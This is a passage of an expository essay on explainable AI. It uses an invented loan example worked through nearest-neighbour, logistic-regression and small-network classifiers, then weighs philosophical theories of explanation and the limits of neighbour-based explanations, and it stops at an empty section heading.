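# Explaining the decisions of nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and deep networks

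## How the three classifiers reach a decision

A classifier sorts cases into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a credit model sorts loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. The sorting rule comes from training data, meaning past cases whose correct categories are known. A list of features describes each case, where a feature is a measured property such as income or the brightness of a pixel.

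The three classifiers differ greatly in what they offer someone who wants to know why a case was classified as it was. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the new case with stored cases and can show the ones it used. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results, and anyone can print those numbers. A deep network passes the features through many layers of arithmetic. Its numbers can be printed too, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them, so engineers usually run a separate method to get an account of a decision. Philosophers have several competing theories of explanation, and whether any of these outputs counts as an explanation depends on which theory is right.

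People want explanations for different purposes. The decision subject (the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant) may want a better result next time, or may want this result overturned. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats these as counterparts, with "recourse" meaning steps that would reverse the outcome, such as paying off outstanding loans, and contesting meaning a challenge to the decision itself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving the decision subject information to use as grounds for demanding that the decision be revoked. According to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who work with a model's output, such as fact-checkers, need to decide whether and how far to rely on it, and explanations can help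 them do so. In France, consumers have had the right since 20 November 2026 to demand a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and a new review of their file by a person, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). The right covers simple rules and thresholds as well as AI, so it would apply to every classifier described below.

### The loan application

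In an invented example, a lender records two features of each customer, income and debt. It standardises both, so that 0 is the average among its customers and 1 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above that average. It has eight old loans on file, four repaid and four in default. A new applicant has an income of -0.2, slightly below average, and a debt of 0.4, somewhat above average.

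| Case | Income | Debt | Outcome | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | Repaid | 1.265 |
| R2 | 0.5 | -0.5 | Repaid | 1.140 |
| R3 | 1.5 | 1 | Repaid | 1.803 |
| R4 | 0 | -1 | Repaid | 1.414 |
| D1 | -1 | 0 | Defaulted | 0.894 |
| D2 | -0.5 | 0.5 | Defaulted | 0.316 |
| D3 | 0 | 1 | Defaulted | 0.632 |
| D4 | -1.5 | -1 | Defaulted | 1.910 |

### A vote among the closest cases

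Training the nearest-neighbour classifier only involves storing the eight cases. When an application arrives, the classifier measures the distance from the applicant to each case, takes the k closest, and assigns the applicant the outcome that most of those k cases had. This lender has chosen k = 3.

Distance here is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in income and debt. For D2 the differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.316. D3 is next at 0.632, then D1 at 0.894. All three borrowers defaulted, so the lender refuses the loan.

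*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule using a ball centred on the applicant, which grows until it holds (k + 1)/2 cases of one class, and that class becomes the prediction. With k = 3, the ball needs two cases of the same class, and it reaches that number at a radius of 0.632, when D3 falls inside. D1 is also one of the three nearest neighbours, but its outcome makes no difference, because if that borrower had repaid, the vote would have been 2 to 1 and the lender would still have refused. Barceló and colleagues keep k odd so that the vote cannot split evenly. Two cases at the same distance can still leave it unclear which ones belong among the k nearest, and their definition settles such ties in favour of the positive class, which here would be repayment.

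The result depends on k and on the scale of the features, both of which are chosen before anyone looks at the applicant. At k = 5 the classifier adds R2 and R1 to the vote, and the lender still refuses the loan, 3 to 2. At k = 7 it also adds R4 and R3, and the applicant gets the loan by 4 votes to 3. A k of 7 is too large for a file of eight cases, but the arithmetic is the same in larger files. Scale matters because it affects which cases count as similar. If the lender had entered income in euros and debt as a fraction of income, differences in income would have far outweighed differences in debt, and the classifier would have picked the cases with similar salaries.

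### A weighted sum

Logistic regression keeps no cases once training is over. It keeps one coefficient per feature: the fixed number by which a linear model multiplies that feature before adding up. (Most such models also add a constant, which in this example is zero.) The total is the log-odds of repayment, meaning the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. With p for the probability of repayment, the lender's model is:

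log-odds = ln(p / (1 - p)) = 1.5 × income - 1.5 × debt

For the applicant this comes to 1.5 × (-0.2) - 1.5 × 0.4 = -0.3 - 0.6 = -0.9. Log-odds of zero would mean an even chance, and a negative value means that default is the likelier outcome. To get back to a probability, the model passes the total through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-log-odds)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.29

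The lender approves applications at 0.5 or above, so it refuses this one. The cut-off is a business decision, not part of the model. A lender charging very high interest might accept a lower cut-off.

An algorithm ordinarily finds the coefficients by searching for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The two coefficients here are set by hand because, without an added penalty on their size, that search would never stop for these eight cases. Every borrower who repaid has a standardised income above their standardised debt, and every defaulter has the reverse. The line where income equals debt therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and scaling the coefficients up always makes the recorded outcomes more probable under the model.

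Other pairs of coefficients, such as 2 for income and -1.5 for debt, also classify all eight cases correctly. A Rashomon set is all the models of a given class that predict about equally well on the same data, and these models can weigh the features quite differently. A feature can also have a large coefficient without being related to the outcome. It may be a suppressor variable, which the model uses to cancel noise in another feature.

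### Layers of units

A deep network also computes weighted sums, but in successive layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without this function, the network would be equivalent to logistic regression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

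The lender's network is tiny. It has one layer of three units, followed by a final sum (real deep networks have many layers, and the largest have billions of weights):

h1 = max(0, income - debt)

h2 = max(0, debt - income)

h3 = max(0, debt - 0.3)

log-odds = 1.5 × h1 - h2 - 3 × h3

The first unit is active when income exceeds debt and the second when debt exceeds income. The third stays at zero until debt passes 0.3, after which it lowers the log-odds further. For the applicant, the units take the values 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the log-odds are 0 - 0.6 - 0.3 = -0.9. The logistic function converts this to 0.29 again, and the lender refuses. The three unit values are the applicant's embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input inside a network. In a large network, an embedding can contain thousands of numbers, with no labels to explain what each one stands for.

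There is no single coefficient for debt in this network. In the applicant's region, where the first unit is at zero and the other two are active, the formula simplifies to 0.9 + income - 4 × debt. For a customer whose income exceeds their debt and whose debt is below 0.3, it simplifies to 1.5 × income - 1.5 × debt, which is exactly the logistic model. So the two models coincide over part of the map and come apart elsewhere. A new applicant with R3's figures, high income and high debt, would find this out. The logistic model gives that person log-odds of 0.75 and a probability of 0.68. The three nearest cases are R3, R1 and D3, two of them repaid, so the nearest-neighbour classifier also favours approval. The network gives -1.35, a probability of about 0.21, and a refusal. (It is wrong about R3 itself, the only one of the eight old loans that it misclassifies.)

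### Kinds of explanation, and two ways to judge them

An interpretable model is one whose own structure is supposed to make sense to people without a separate method to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. Nearest neighbours and logistic regression are usually called interpretable, while deep networks usually need post-hoc explanations. This division is less reliable than it looks, partly because "interpretable" has several senses. In KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton raised the case of a linear model with a million features, where the evidence for a prediction may be spread across all of them. A summary that mentioned a few prominent coefficients might not describe the model's behaviour at all. A patient reader can work through the lender's network by hand, even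 though it is called a "black box".

Several kinds of explanation recur in the research literature:

- A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides a model's output among the features of one input. Calculating the scores often requires a baseline, a reference input with which to compare the case. If the baseline is the average customer, at (0, 0), the logistic model's -0.9 divides into -0.3 for income and -0.6 for debt.
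- An example-based explanation points to particular training cases instead of features, as when the lender produces the file on D2.
- A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to be different.
- A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

An explanation can be good in more than one way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how right it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that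 is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue that readers cannot check faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They do not think it sensible to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation loses something by simplifying, so it is more useful to ask how much it loses.

Sun adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user do what they set out to do. Sun also points out that researchers have to measure faithfulness through indirect tests because they cannot directly observe how a language model arrives at its output. For the invented lender, every step of all three procedures is shown, so researchers could compare an explanation directly with the computation.

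Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Your debt is too high for your income." This explanation is equally plausible whichever classifier the lender used. For the logistic model it is almost complete, because the two coefficients are equal and opposite, so the model uses only the difference between income and debt. For the network it accounts for the second unit, which contributes 0.6 of the 0.9, but omits the surcharge on debt above 0.3, which contributes the rest. The nearest-neighbour classifier never compares the applicant's debt with their income. It measures the applicant's distance from D2, D3 and D1, who all defaulted.

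All three classifiers refuse the loan, and two of them arrive at the same log-odds. Do their explanations agree as well?

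## What an explanation is

A refused loan raises several questions, and whether the three explanations agree depends on which question each one answers. One question is why the model gave this output. For logistic regression, the answer is that the weighted sum was below the cut-off. Another is why training produced this model, which depends on the eight old loans, the search procedure and choices such as k = 3. A third is why people with this income and this debt default. The answer to that involves jobs, rents, illness and interest rates, none of which are in the lender's file.

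Explanations of a model are easily confused with explanations of the world. "Your debt is too high for your income" could describe what the software calculated or how borrowers behave. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that most methods in explainable AI serve to show how a model works rather than how the world works, although researchers sometimes also use them to look for structure in the data. For example, the surcharge on debt explains why the network would refuse anyone with R3's figures, but it doesn't explain a default, because borrower R3 repaid.

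### Explaining, justifying and understanding

In ordinary English, explaining a decision often means defending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists this among the uses of the word that philosophers' models of explanation are not intended to capture. Those models concern why things happen. Suppose a clerk typed the applicant's debt as 0.4 when it was really -0.4. The arithmetic still explains the refusal, but the refusal is wrong because all three classifiers would approve the loan with the correct figure. Conversely, a lender might defend its network by pointing to years of accurate predictions without being able to say how the network reached any of them. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, conclude that being able to explain an AI system is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify using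 it.

An explanation also differs from the understanding it produces. General relativity explains why the sun bends starlight, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, its field equations may help a physicist understand this and mean nothing to a layperson. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can also give the reader an illusion of understanding. Except for van Fraassen, the philosophers below tried to say what makes an explanation correct and left its effect on the reader for later.

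### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the account from which most later ones depart. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then climbs, because the glass warms first and expands, making more room, and then the mercury warms and expands by more than the glass did. Particular facts and general laws together imply what happened. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation of this kind:

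- The description of the event must follow logically from it.
- It must contain general laws, and the deduction must actually need them.
- Experiment or observation must be able to test it, at least in principle.
- Its statements must be true.

They added that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have predicted the event.

The logistic model does well here, because the coefficients, the cut-off and the applicant's two figures imply the refusal, and a clerk who had them could have predicted it. A list of neighbours does worse. The fact that D2, D3 and D1 defaulted implies nothing about this applicant unless we add that these are the closest cases and that the majority of the closest three decides. Hempel and Oppenheim made a very similar point in reply to the economist W. S. Jevons, who had held that pointing out a resemblance can be an explanation in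 itself, as when astronomers found that shooting stars are pieces of comets. They replied that this explains the light in the sky only if one already knows that friction produces heat and light. In their view, a similarity explains nothing unless a law is at least tacitly assumed. The voting rule can serve as that law when we explain the model's output, but nobody has supplied a law that explains why such people default.

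The voting rule may not be a law. Hempel contrasted the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the supposed fact that every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, which is an accident and does not explain anyone's baldness. The lender's rule is more like a law than that, since it also covers people who never applied, but it describes a single program, which the lender could replace at any time. Schuster and Boge discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues that treats a deep network's configuration as the lawlike premise and the input as the particular fact, so that every classification automatically has a deductive explanation. They doubt that a network is anything like a law.

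A worse problem, which has nothing to do with laws, is that a valid deduction from true premises may not explain its conclusion. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, given the loan applicant's log-odds of -0.9 and income of -0.2, the logistic formula implies a debt of (0.9 - 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.4. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but nobody would say that the applicant is in debt because the lender's model scored them at -0.9.

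The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the other standard counterexample. All men who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The lender could write a letter that follows the same pattern and is true of the logistic model: "We refuse everyone whose debt exceeds their income and who applies on a Tuesday, and you applied on a Tuesday."

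### Relevance and causes

Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, recalls that Hempel treated every explanation, deductive or inductive, as an argument. Salmon's first alternative abandoned this view, because an irrelevant premise can ruin an explanation without harming an argument. He called a property C statistically relevant to an outcome B, within a population A, when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). An explanation then consists of three pieces of information: the overall probability of the outcome, a division of the population into groups that no other relevant property would split further, with the probability of the outcome in each, and the group to which the individual belongs. Among men, taking birth control pills does not change the probability of pregnancy, so the pills are not part of the explanation of why a man does not become pregnant.

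For the logistic model's refusals, the division has only two groups. Everyone whose debt exceeds their income gets a refusal, and nobody else does. Tuesday drops out at once. (The nearest-neighbour classifier also divides applicants in two, but along a jagged border that depends on the stored cases, and a list of three neighbours does not say where the border runs.)

The account has a stranger consequence for defaults than for refusals. The logistic model gives the applicant a 0.29 probability of repaying. If no other property mattered, the same figures would explain a default if the applicant defaulted and repayment if the applicant repaid. Salmon accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours the view that such statistics explain why one group has a higher rate than another, not why a particular person defaulted or repaid. On that view, a lender who gives default rates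 as the reason for one person's expected default is answering a question about groups.

Statistical relevance also fails to pick out causes. A fall in air pressure moves the barometer and brings the storm, but the same correlations could have come from a chain in which each event causes the next. So Salmon turned to physical processes. On his account, a causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, whereas a shadow distorted at one point does not stay distorted. Explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and collisions that led to it. This solves the flagpole problem, since the light travels past the pole to the ground. The pills remain a problem, as Christopher Hitchcock showed in 1995, because dissolving in John Jones's stomach and entering his blood are causal processes too. Similarly, a billiard cue passes both momentum and a smudge of chalk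 to the ball, and the theory gives no reason to say that only the momentum matters. In 1997 Salmon conceded that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance. Tracing the electrical currents in the lender's computer would likewise fail to show what mattered to the decision.

### What would have happened otherwise

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) made relevance central to explanation. On this account, an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the textbook formula for the electric field around a long charged wire gives the field's strength and shows how it would change with more charge or at a greater distance. It also shows that the field would be the same whether the wire were copper or iron.

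A falling barometer usually signals a storm, but turning the dial by hand will not cause one. To rule out misleading what-ifs like this, Woodward defined an intervention on a factor X, made to test whether Y responds. The intervention must be the only source of the change in X, must affect Y only through X, and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. A generalisation explains if it still holds under some range of interventions, which Woodward calls invariance. This deals with both hard cases. Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but sloping the ground to lengthen the shadow does not change the pole, so the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Taking away John Jones's pills would not make him pregnant, so the pills do not explain why he is not.

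Regression coefficients are one of Woodward's examples. An equation might relate a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation explains the height if changing the water changes the height by the amount the coefficient indicates, even though it would fail for a plant heated to 1000°C. Otherwise, it only describes a pattern in the data. The coefficients in the lender's software easily meet this condition, because typing a different debt into the form is a clean intervention, and each extra unit lowers the log-odds by 1.5. So the coefficients explain the software's output, but it is much less clear whether they explain default. If losing a job pushes people into debt and also stops them from repaying, clearing someone's debt would leave much of the risk in place.

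The limits of invariance matter more for the network. At the applicant's figures, each unit of debt takes 4 off the log-odds, but this rate holds only over a narrow range. The surcharge disappears once debt falls to 0.3, and below that each unit takes off only 1. Cutting the debt by 0.225 would therefore raise the score from -0.9 to -0.375, not to zero as a constant rate of 4 would imply, and the applicant would get another refusal.

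If just one of the three borrowers D1, D2 and D3 had repaid, the lender would still have refused. So no single file in the list of neighbours makes a difference to the decision, though any two together do. Woodward knew that cases with several sufficient causes are a problem for accounts of this kind. In 1997 he avoided them by considering only general patterns and averages, but an applicant can't do that when looking at three particular files.

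### Parts, and how many of them to mention

In biology an explanation is often a description of parts and how they work together. On the mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes it, one explains an outcome by showing the organised components that produce it. A clinical trial may show that a drug works without showing its mechanism. The nearest-neighbour classifier's mechanism is to measure, sort and count, and the list of neighbours is what it has in hand just before the count. In logistic regression the coefficients are the working parts, so little remains to uncover. (Finding comparable parts inside a large network is a research field of its own.)

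Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver has argued that even the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse is only a "mechanism sketch", because it includes a role for channels in the cell membrane but doesn't specify which molecules open and close them. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Some parts of a system also have no effect on the outcome being explained, as with the pills in John Jones's blood. Craver draws on Woodward's interventions to decide which parts count.

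To decide what an explanation can leave out, Michael Strevens starts with premises that describe an event's causes and imply that it happened, then removes or weakens every premise he can while the event still follows. An explanation of why a window broke can omit almost everything about the shape of the stone, because the shape affected only how the glass broke. John Jones's pills are also left out, because he would not have become pregnant without them. The length of the flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height, because Strevens requires the deduction to run in the same direction as the causes.

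In the lender's network, explaining the applicant's score of -0.9 requires both the second unit's -0.6 and the surcharge's -0.3. To explain the refusal, one can leave out the surcharge, since -0.6 is already below zero, and weaken the rest to "debt exceeds income", because the network refuses everyone whose debt exceeds their income. The letter reading "Your debt is too high for your income" therefore omits a third of the score but fully explains the refusal. Whether an explanation is complete depends on whether it concerns the score or the decision.

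### An answer to somebody's question

van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, retells the flagpole as a story. A guest at a French country house asks why the tower must cast such a long shadow over the terrace. The owner says that he built it 175 feet high in memory of Marie Antoinette, and that the height fixes the shadow. A maid later tells the guest something else: the owner had killed a woman he loved, and had vowed that the tower's shadow would cover the place where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that tall. Now the shadow seems to explain the height.

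For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Three things fix the question: a topic (the lender refused this applicant), a contrast class of alternatives that did not happen, and a relevance relation, meaning the sort of reason the person wants. A good answer is probably true, favours the topic over the alternatives, and does not become redundant given a better answer. Van Fraassen illustrates the last test with a university that admits women at a lower rate than men only because more women apply to the departments that reject most people. If Janet was not admitted, "Janet applied in history" makes "Janet is a woman" redundant as an answer to why. Similarly, the fact that John Jones is a man makes his taking birth control pills redundant as an explanation of why he did not become pregnant.

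The contrast can change the answer even when the model stays the same. Suppose the logistic model approved a customer with the applicant's debt of 0.4 but an income of 0.5. If the applicant asks why the two decisions differed, the answer is income. If the model also approved someone with the applicant's income of -0.2 but a debt of -0.5, the answer for that comparison is debt. Methods that score features against a baseline have to choose such a contrast, whether or not their users notice.

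Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. If anything can count as relevant, then the positions of the planets can explain the time of someone's death. One can reply that accepted science rules out astrology, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, accepted science then supplies most of the restriction on what counts as relevant. Kitcher and Salmon also thought that the tower example proves less than it seems to, because the owner's wish for a shadow, not the shadow itself, explained the height. The main objection also applies to the more ordinary case of the lender. "Your score was below our cut-off" is true, and because it implies the refusal, it favours the topic as strongly as an answer can. But the applicant wanted another sort of reason, and nothing in the theory requires the lender to take that into account.

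Much of *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) is based on Tim Miller's 2017 survey of research in psychology and other social sciences on how people explain things to one another. The paper concludes from this survey that an explanation should be contrastive, selective and social. Such an explanation shows why one thing happened rather than another, picks out a few of the many causes, and is part of an exchange in which the listener can ask follow-up questions. Miller and colleagues also reviewed a reading list on explainable AI and found that none of its papers drew on social-science research about explanation.

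People do not select causes arbitrarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments in which people preferred explanations that would still hold if circumstances changed, and others in which they preferred the description of a cause that made the greatest difference to the probability of the effect. The description "debt exceeds income" makes the greatest possible difference to the probability that the logistic model refuses a loan, raising it from 0 to 1. "Above-average debt" makes a smaller difference, since a customer with high debt and higher income gets the loan. People seem to want roughly the kind of explanation that Salmon and Woodward were trying to define.

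### The complete printout

The lender could also give the applicant its whole network, which consists of 13 numbers: two weights and a constant for each of the three units, and three weights and a constant for the final sum. Together with the applicant's figures and the rules of arithmetic, these numbers imply the refusal, which meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions if a network can stand in for a law. Anyone with the numbers could also work out the answer to every what-if question about the output, and they describe the mechanism in as much detail as Craver could require. Yet an applicant who asked why they had been refused and received 13 numbers, or several billion for a larger network, would reasonably feel that they had not been given an answer.

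One diagnosis is that the models are too large. Schuster and Boge quote Anders Søgaard's point that nobody can hold so many parameters in memory. They write that the most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which would be too complex to understand. Size is surely part of the trouble with large networks, but it does not explain why even 13 numbers are so unhelpful.

A second diagnosis is that the printout does not separate what matters from what does not. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with a gas that expands into a larger container. Suppose someone could trace the path of each of its 6 × 10²³ molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this account would still omit the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, a trace of one applicant's numbers through the network does not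 show how many other applicants would have received the same decision, or what they have in common.

Someone can work out that the lender's network approves a loan exactly when income is at least as high as debt and also at least as high as three times debt minus 0.6. This rule reproduces every decision the network will make, and it follows from the 13 numbers, so it contains no new information. But it explains the decisions in a way that the printout does not, because it leaves out everything that affects only the score and uses income and debt, which already mean something to the reader. Boge, in an earlier paper that Schuster and Boge quote, describes a network's weights and activations as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". In a network that classifies photographs, the inputs are pixels, and perhaps nobody knows a short rule that explains its decisions in this way.

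Not every theory of explanation can account for this difference. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's early theory cannot show why a high-level explanation is ever better than a fine-grained one, because both answer what-if questions. Peter Railton described an "ideal explanatory text" that contains every cause and law that bears on an event. On this view, the printout looks like the ideal and ordinary explanations are extracts from it. But Railton recognised that any true statement that narrows down what the text contains would then be explanatory, so "The network has more than a billion weights" would help to explain a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that an explanation can hardly give its users understanding through facts that are hidden from all of them.

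Strevens's and van Fraassen's accounts do better. A full printout of the model fails as an explanation on Strevens's account because it keeps details that make no difference, and on van Fraassen's because it answers no particular question. The printout can still help an engineer looking for a bug, who may need the weights that an applicant does not. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe simplified copies of a model as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. The description fits a full printout even better, since the printout contains all the information needed for an explanation but the reader still has to construct it. Whether a simplified copy that is partly false can explain anything is a separate dispute.

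### Assumptions that methods bring with them

Explanation methods embody answers to these questions, often without their designers saying so. Mattioli and colleagues examined well-known methods to see what each assumes about whether an explanation exists independently of us, and whether we can know it. Four of the methods are close technical relatives, all built on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. (For the network at the applicant's figures, the gradients are 1 for income and -4 for debt.)

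| Method | What it treats as an explanation | How its designers supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | A fact about the model, which calculus gives directly | The mathematics itself |
| Grad-CAM | A fact about the model, seen from a limited viewpoint | How well its maps locate objects in images |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Scores for the inputs that add up to roughly the output | How convincing the pictures look |
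| Integrated Gradients | A comparison with a reference input | Argument about what such a comparison should satisfy |

Mattioli and colleagues label the four logical positivist, contemporary realist, interpretive and postmodern. The labels are debatable. "Postmodern", for example, is an odd word for a calculation that gives any two engineers the same result if they use the same reference input. But the differences in the table are real. Showing that a method's pictures look right to people is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

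The correct explanation of a deep network's output is usually unknown, so Schuster and Boge propose robustness as a substitute, meaning that different methods should give consistent explanations in comparable situations. Because all the methods might be wrong together, Schuster and Boge first require each method to give consistent results across related cases. But Mattioli and colleagues warn that comparing methods with different assumptions may be difficult or even meaningless. Two methods can disagree about a loan decision because one of them is faulty, or because one measures the effect of a tiny change in debt and the other makes a comparison with the average customer. Agreement between methods is good evidence only after someone has checked that they measure the same thing.

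*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) recommends choosing the kind of explanation according to its purpose. Feature scores may be enough to tell a patient about a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an operation needs to know what the operation would change, which requires a counterfactual or a mechanism.

### Whether interpretability is the right thing to ask for

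Maya Krishnan thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Against Interpretability*, summarised by Andrea Pederferri in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is neither clear nor easy to put into practice, and that people mostly want it as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. Krishnan thinks they would do better to pursue those goals directly, with whatever tools work. Lipton had already found, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that researchers wanted interpretability for diverse and occasionally conflicting reasons.

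Krishnan's argument is convincing for some goals. One can find out whether a lender refuses one group more often than another by counting refusals, which is no harder for a network that nobody understands than for a linear model. Alex London has made a related case in medicine, where doctors successfully use treatments whose workings they do not understand. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, London holds that accuracy should come first and that demanding explanations could delay systems that would help patients. Christian Herzog replies that trust requires justification and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations in medicine to meet scientific standards, with causal hypotheses that someone could test and refute.

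London's argument is about policy, and it is strongest where a regulator can test a system on thousands of patients and compare the results. But a low overall error rate doesn't help the applicant whose debt a clerk entered with the wrong sign, and neither does proof that the lender treats all groups alike. To get the decision corrected, the applicant needs to know that the lender used their debt and what figure it had. That is much less than a full account of the model, and a copy of the form might be enough to provide it.

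## Similar past cases as an explanation

Many researchers consider nearest-neighbour classifiers self-explanatory. They argue that people can understand the output because they can inspect the neighbours that determine it. For example, if the lender refuses a loan because D2, D3 and D1 defaulted, it can hand over those three files, since nothing else went into the vote.

The argument is a good one when applied to developers. As *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out, a developer whose classifier keeps making mistakes can look up the neighbours behind each mistake, see why they tend to have the wrong labels, and choose better features or a better measure of distance. But Barceló and colleagues call the general view "overly simplistic", and both of its premises need qualifying.

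### What makes two cases similar

The three files determine the refusal only once the lender has decided how to measure distance. Suppose it multiplies every debt by ten before comparing cases, or every income by ten:

| Scale | Three nearest cases, with distances | Vote to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both features standardised | D2 (0.32), D3 (0.63), D1 (0.89) | 3 to 0 |
| Debt multiplied by ten | D2 (1.04), D1 (4.08), R1 (4.18) | 2 to 1 |
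| Income multiplied by ten | D3 (2.09), R4 (2.44), D2 (3.00) | 2 to 1 |

The lender refuses the loan in all three rows but cites different borrowers, and in two of the rows one of those borrowers repaid. No rescaling of the two features would get this applicant the loan at k = 3. R1, R2 and R3 each have at least two defaulters ahead of them at any scale, because those defaulters are at least as close to the applicant on both features. The list can therefore never contain two borrowers who repaid. Only D2 is on the list at every scale, so the evidence cited for the refusal is much less stable than the refusal itself.

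Changing the scale amounts to putting weights into the distance formula:

distance² = (a × difference in income)² + (b × difference in debt)²

The list of neighbours does not show a and b, although they determine who is on it. Standardising the features, as the lender did, gives them equal weight even if they are not equally relevant. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that irrelevant features, or scales that do not match the features' relevance, can severely reduce a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy.

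In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) used the five nearest patients to predict diabetes in 154 people from eight standardised measurements. On average, the neighbours matched each patient more closely on skin thickness than on glucose, although glucose is a primary risk factor, and 68.8% of the predictions were correct. When they measured distance in a network's embedding instead, the neighbours matched most closely on glucose and accuracy rose to 75.3%. A doctor shown the first set of neighbours would have seen five real patients and a correct count of their outcomes, but no sign that these neighbours tended to match more closely on skin thickness than on glucose.

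The number of neighbours matters too. With k = 1, the lender would rely on D2 alone, and if a clerk had recorded that loan as repaid by mistake, the applicant would get the loan. A larger k protects against such errors but gives people more to read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that a person cannot work through the vote when k is very high. Miftachov and colleagues measured this trade-off on 55 datasets, again using distances in an embedding. With k fixed at 5, average accuracy was 81.28%. Tuning k for accuracy raised it to 82.79%, but the average prediction then drew on about 12% of the training cases. For a lender with 10,000 old loans, that would mean reading about 1,200 files per applicant.

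### Distances with many features

Distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two cases on one feature averages 1/6, so with d features the squared distance averages d/6. Large differences on some features offset small ones on others, so the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. It is about 1.18/√d as a share of the average, which is 84% for two features, 17% for 50 and less than 4% for 1,000. With 1,000 features, almost all cases are about equally far apart.

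*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that, for 10,000 random points with 50 features, the median distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, while two points in the set were 2.87 apart on average. With two features, the same calculation gives roughly 0.005 and 0.52. Beyer and colleagues (1999), quoted in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), call a search for the nearest neighbour unstable, for a chosen margin ε, if most cases are less than (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one. In the example with 50 features, a typical search is unstable at a margin of 50%.

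Having many features is usually less of a problem with real data than with random numbers. Income, rent and the value of someone's car tend to rise together, so these three features may carry little more information than one. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* gives this as a reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate with many features. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) adds that neighbours can reflect the true pattern in the data even when noise makes up most of the distance between them.

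Good accuracy doesn't make the nearest cases a good explanation. If a whole cluster of borrowers is at about the same distance from the applicant, and nearly all of them defaulted, the vote will be right whichever three are nearest. But which three are nearest is close to chance, and adding one trivial feature might replace them all. The lender would do better to describe the cluster than to cite three of its members.

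### Seeing a case and seeing why it counts
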